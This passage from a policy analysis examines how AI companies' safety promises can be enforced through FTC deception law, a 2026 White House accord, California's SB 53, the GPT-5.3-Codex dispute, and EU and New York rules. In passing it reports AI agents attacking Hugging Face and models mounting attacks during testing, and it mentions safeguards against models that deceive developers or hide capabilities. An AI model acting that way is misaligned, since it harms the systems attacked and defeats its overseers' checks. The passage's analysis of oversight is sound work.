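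The FTC also has to show that the promise mattered to customers. It presumes that express claims matter, which helps its case when a company advertises a specific safety promise. A promise deep inside a safety framework is a weaker basis for a case, because few people paying for a chatbot will have read it.

A company that sincerely promises to do something next year and then changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. A deception claim is stronger if the company leaves the promise on its website after it has stopped keeping it.

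xAI's breach of its own honesty limit with Grok Code Fast 1 is about as good a candidate as the public record offers, because the promise was specific and it was false for that model. But xAI published the failing score itself, so it could argue that anyone who read the model card knew the truth. The FTC would also have to show that people choosing a coding model cared about the limit.

The FTC may not want to bring even a good case. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency still pursues companies for false claims about AI products but has cut back on enforcement over what the products can do. A broken safety promise fits the first category better. In April 2026, when only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, Chairman Andrew Ferguson told senators that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong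 2026, *Transcript*).

In July the FTC proposed a policy on AI systems that secretly distort their answers. Mondaq reports that, under the proposal, a false answer caused by a technical limitation wouldn't be deceptive by itself. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's misbehaviour probably wouldn't prove deception by itself either. The FTC would need to find that what the company did differed from what it told its customers.

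### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Going by the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
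2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and oversees the response.

The first layer could matter a good deal for monitoring because it applies during training, so it should cover models that a company never releases. But outsiders may not learn what the controls reveal, because the auditor's reports go to the board committee and the companies did not commit to publishing them.

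Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common auditor or testing method.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the signatories didn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then audit them, and two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but anyone can confirm these gaps from the accord's wording.

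Londono (2026) takes a more favourable view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono argues that the accord is flexible, because companies can choose their own methods, and possibly enforceable, because the FTC may be able to act if a company breaks its public promise. The case for flexibility is reasonable, since detailed technical rules could quickly go out of date, as National Law Review also argues. Londono still thinks the accord leaves important questions unanswered.

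The argument against the accord is that it adds little to what the companies already did or had promised. All six had published safety frameworks by December 2025. OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024, and more than two weeks before the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start".

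The critics are largely right about OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside audits may be a bigger step for the other four companies. A promise to continue an existing practice also has some value if it makes the practice harder to drop. Whether it does depends on the enforcement Londono has in mind.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories' representatives and announced the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some of the commitments would now be much easier to test under deception law than others.

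| Commitment | Wording | How hard a breach would be to prove |
|---|---|---|
| External auditor | "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 | Easy, if the company has no contract with one by then |
| Plan for internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 | Easy, because anyone can look for the announcement |
| Quality of the controls | "robust internal controls" | Hard, because nobody has defined "robust" |
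| Minimum standards | Have them in place by 31 January 2027 | Easy if the company has none, hard if it has weak ones |
| Hacking | "ensure that its models do not hack" | An incident may be easy to show, but the company could say it promised controls and not a perfect record |
| Board committee | "will aim to have" it meet by 31 January 2027 | Hard, because a company can miss the date and still have aimed for it |

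The dates are an improvement, but they appear in a White House statement. The FTC would have a stronger case if each company repeated them to its customers in its own name. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls worked, while the December statement describes it as monitoring "model safety", which could be broader. A company could also meet the December deadline without publicly naming its auditor.

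The administration may yet propose something firmer than the accord. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from its announcement on 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report is due at about the same time as the accord's last current deadline. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

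### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC was already investigating AI companies when they signed the accord. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that a spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September but gave no details. Ferguson opened it before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, according to a Reuters report relayed in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so neither the accord nor that disclosure can have prompted it.

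CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* and Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) show that the FTC has since confirmed more, but many of the details still come from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October | An FTC spokesperson confirmed it |
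| Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | Axios reported it, partly from an unnamed source |
| On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives | A spokesperson confirmed the demand but didn't name the executives |
| People at other AI companies received similar demands | A spokesperson said so without giving details |
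| OpenAI's executives were among them | Unconfirmed |
| The inquiry includes METR | A senior FTC official told Reuters |
| The FTC has sent METR a demand | No public report; Axios' source expected later demands to outside organisations |
| A company broke the law | The FTC has announced no such finding and no legal action |

No public evidence suggests that the FTC suspects METR of wrongdoing, although Capelouto and Gold's (2026) headline, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, names it alongside the two developers. METR has reviewed safety incidents at both companies and may simply hold evidence useful to the inquiry.

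A legal demand to METR could get around some of the limits on what evaluators may publish. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement may know that a company's public statement is misleading but be unable to tell anyone. Such an agreement doesn't normally excuse the reviewer from answering a lawful subpoena. However, developers may show evaluators less if they expect the evaluators' notes to reach the government.

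The FTC hasn't confirmed that it is investigating broken pledges. The reported request for marketing materials would help it compare what the companies told customers with how they protected them. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices without showing that a company made any promise.

Ferguson also co-chairs an AI task force created by Trump, according to Infobae. The task force appears to have met the accord's signatories in December. If so, he is investigating two companies while helping them carry out a voluntary agreement. The investigation gives the companies a reason to cooperate, but he may also be reluctant to bring a case that would discredit an agreement signed by the president.

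Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing documents that the investigation could be expensive and could lead to changes in how it designs its models, Infobae reports. Its prospectus also mentioned "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. These warnings describe risks rather than actual losses, and they concern harmful conduct by AI systems more than broken promises. But a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for a materially misleading prospectus, so safety claims made there carry a legal risk that claims in a blog post may not.

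Other cases don't depend on the FTC. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over harm to children who use ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A separate class action accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law through the attack on Hugging Face, Duball reports. Both cases could produce internal documents that outside monitors would not otherwise see, but neither shows that a court will enforce a frontier safety pledge.

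### How SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but breaks the law if it then ignores them.

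This removes the hardest parts of the deception test, because California's attorney general doesn't have to show that a customer read the framework, believed it or cared about it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

SB 53 also sets a deadline that the 2023 White House commitments lacked. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Delays in publishing reports, like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, would probably be illegal today if the model were above the compute threshold.

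The law still lets a company rewrite its framework, even to weaken a promise, so a change like Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge can be legal. If a company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This gives monitors an official explanation to examine, though they may receive it up to a month after the company has begun to rely on the new text.

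The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can hardly violate a sentence about what it "may" do, and xAI's framework has several such sentences. An attorney general could much more easily enforce a numerical limit, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to remove it.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and the largest developers do so far faster. For a valuable model, the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the gain from an early launch. Bad publicity and the disclosure of internal documents in a court case could hurt the company more than the fine.

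SB 53 also covers some internal deployment. Large developers must submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The public doesn't get these documents. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which may help uncover a breach that leaves no public trace.

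### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In an early test of SB 53, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had released the model on 5 February and, as a precaution, treated it as its first at the High level for cybersecurity.

The dispute is over which safeguards OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. For models with High cyber capability, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in case a model deceives its developers or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If that is true, OpenAI failed to follow its published framework, which violates SB 53 even if the model harmed nobody.

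OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability, but it concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked it. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

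OpenAI's interpretation makes some technical sense, because a model that can find security flaws but can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack on its own. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained what it had meant only when it released a model to which the stricter reading would have applied. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to amend the framework and give its reasons before the launch.

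Unlike in the earlier disputes over scope, a court could decide what the words meant. The attorney general would have to bring the case, because The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53. The attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a case, so the complaint has led to public argument but no ruling.

### What other laws give outside monitors

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models write a risk framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The public may get only summaries of these documents, but a monitor who notices a suspicious gap can ask the AI Office to look into it.

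The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. For a company with sales of $10 billion, that would be $300 million, or 300 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Newsit relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting in December 2026 or January 2027, over their models' attacks during testing. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their answers. The companies may argue that the AI Act's research exemptions apply to these incidents.

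New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's SB 53 does. It also gives the state a register of developers and faster incident reports, due within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company that repeats a breach risks a larger fine than it would in California.

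Illinois has chosen outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. A mandatory audit would help most with duties that the public can't observe, such as protecting model weights or controlling a model used only in-house. How much it helps outside monitors depends on what they can read afterwards. If they see only a statement that an audit took place, they can confirm that the company hired an auditor but not that it kept its promises.
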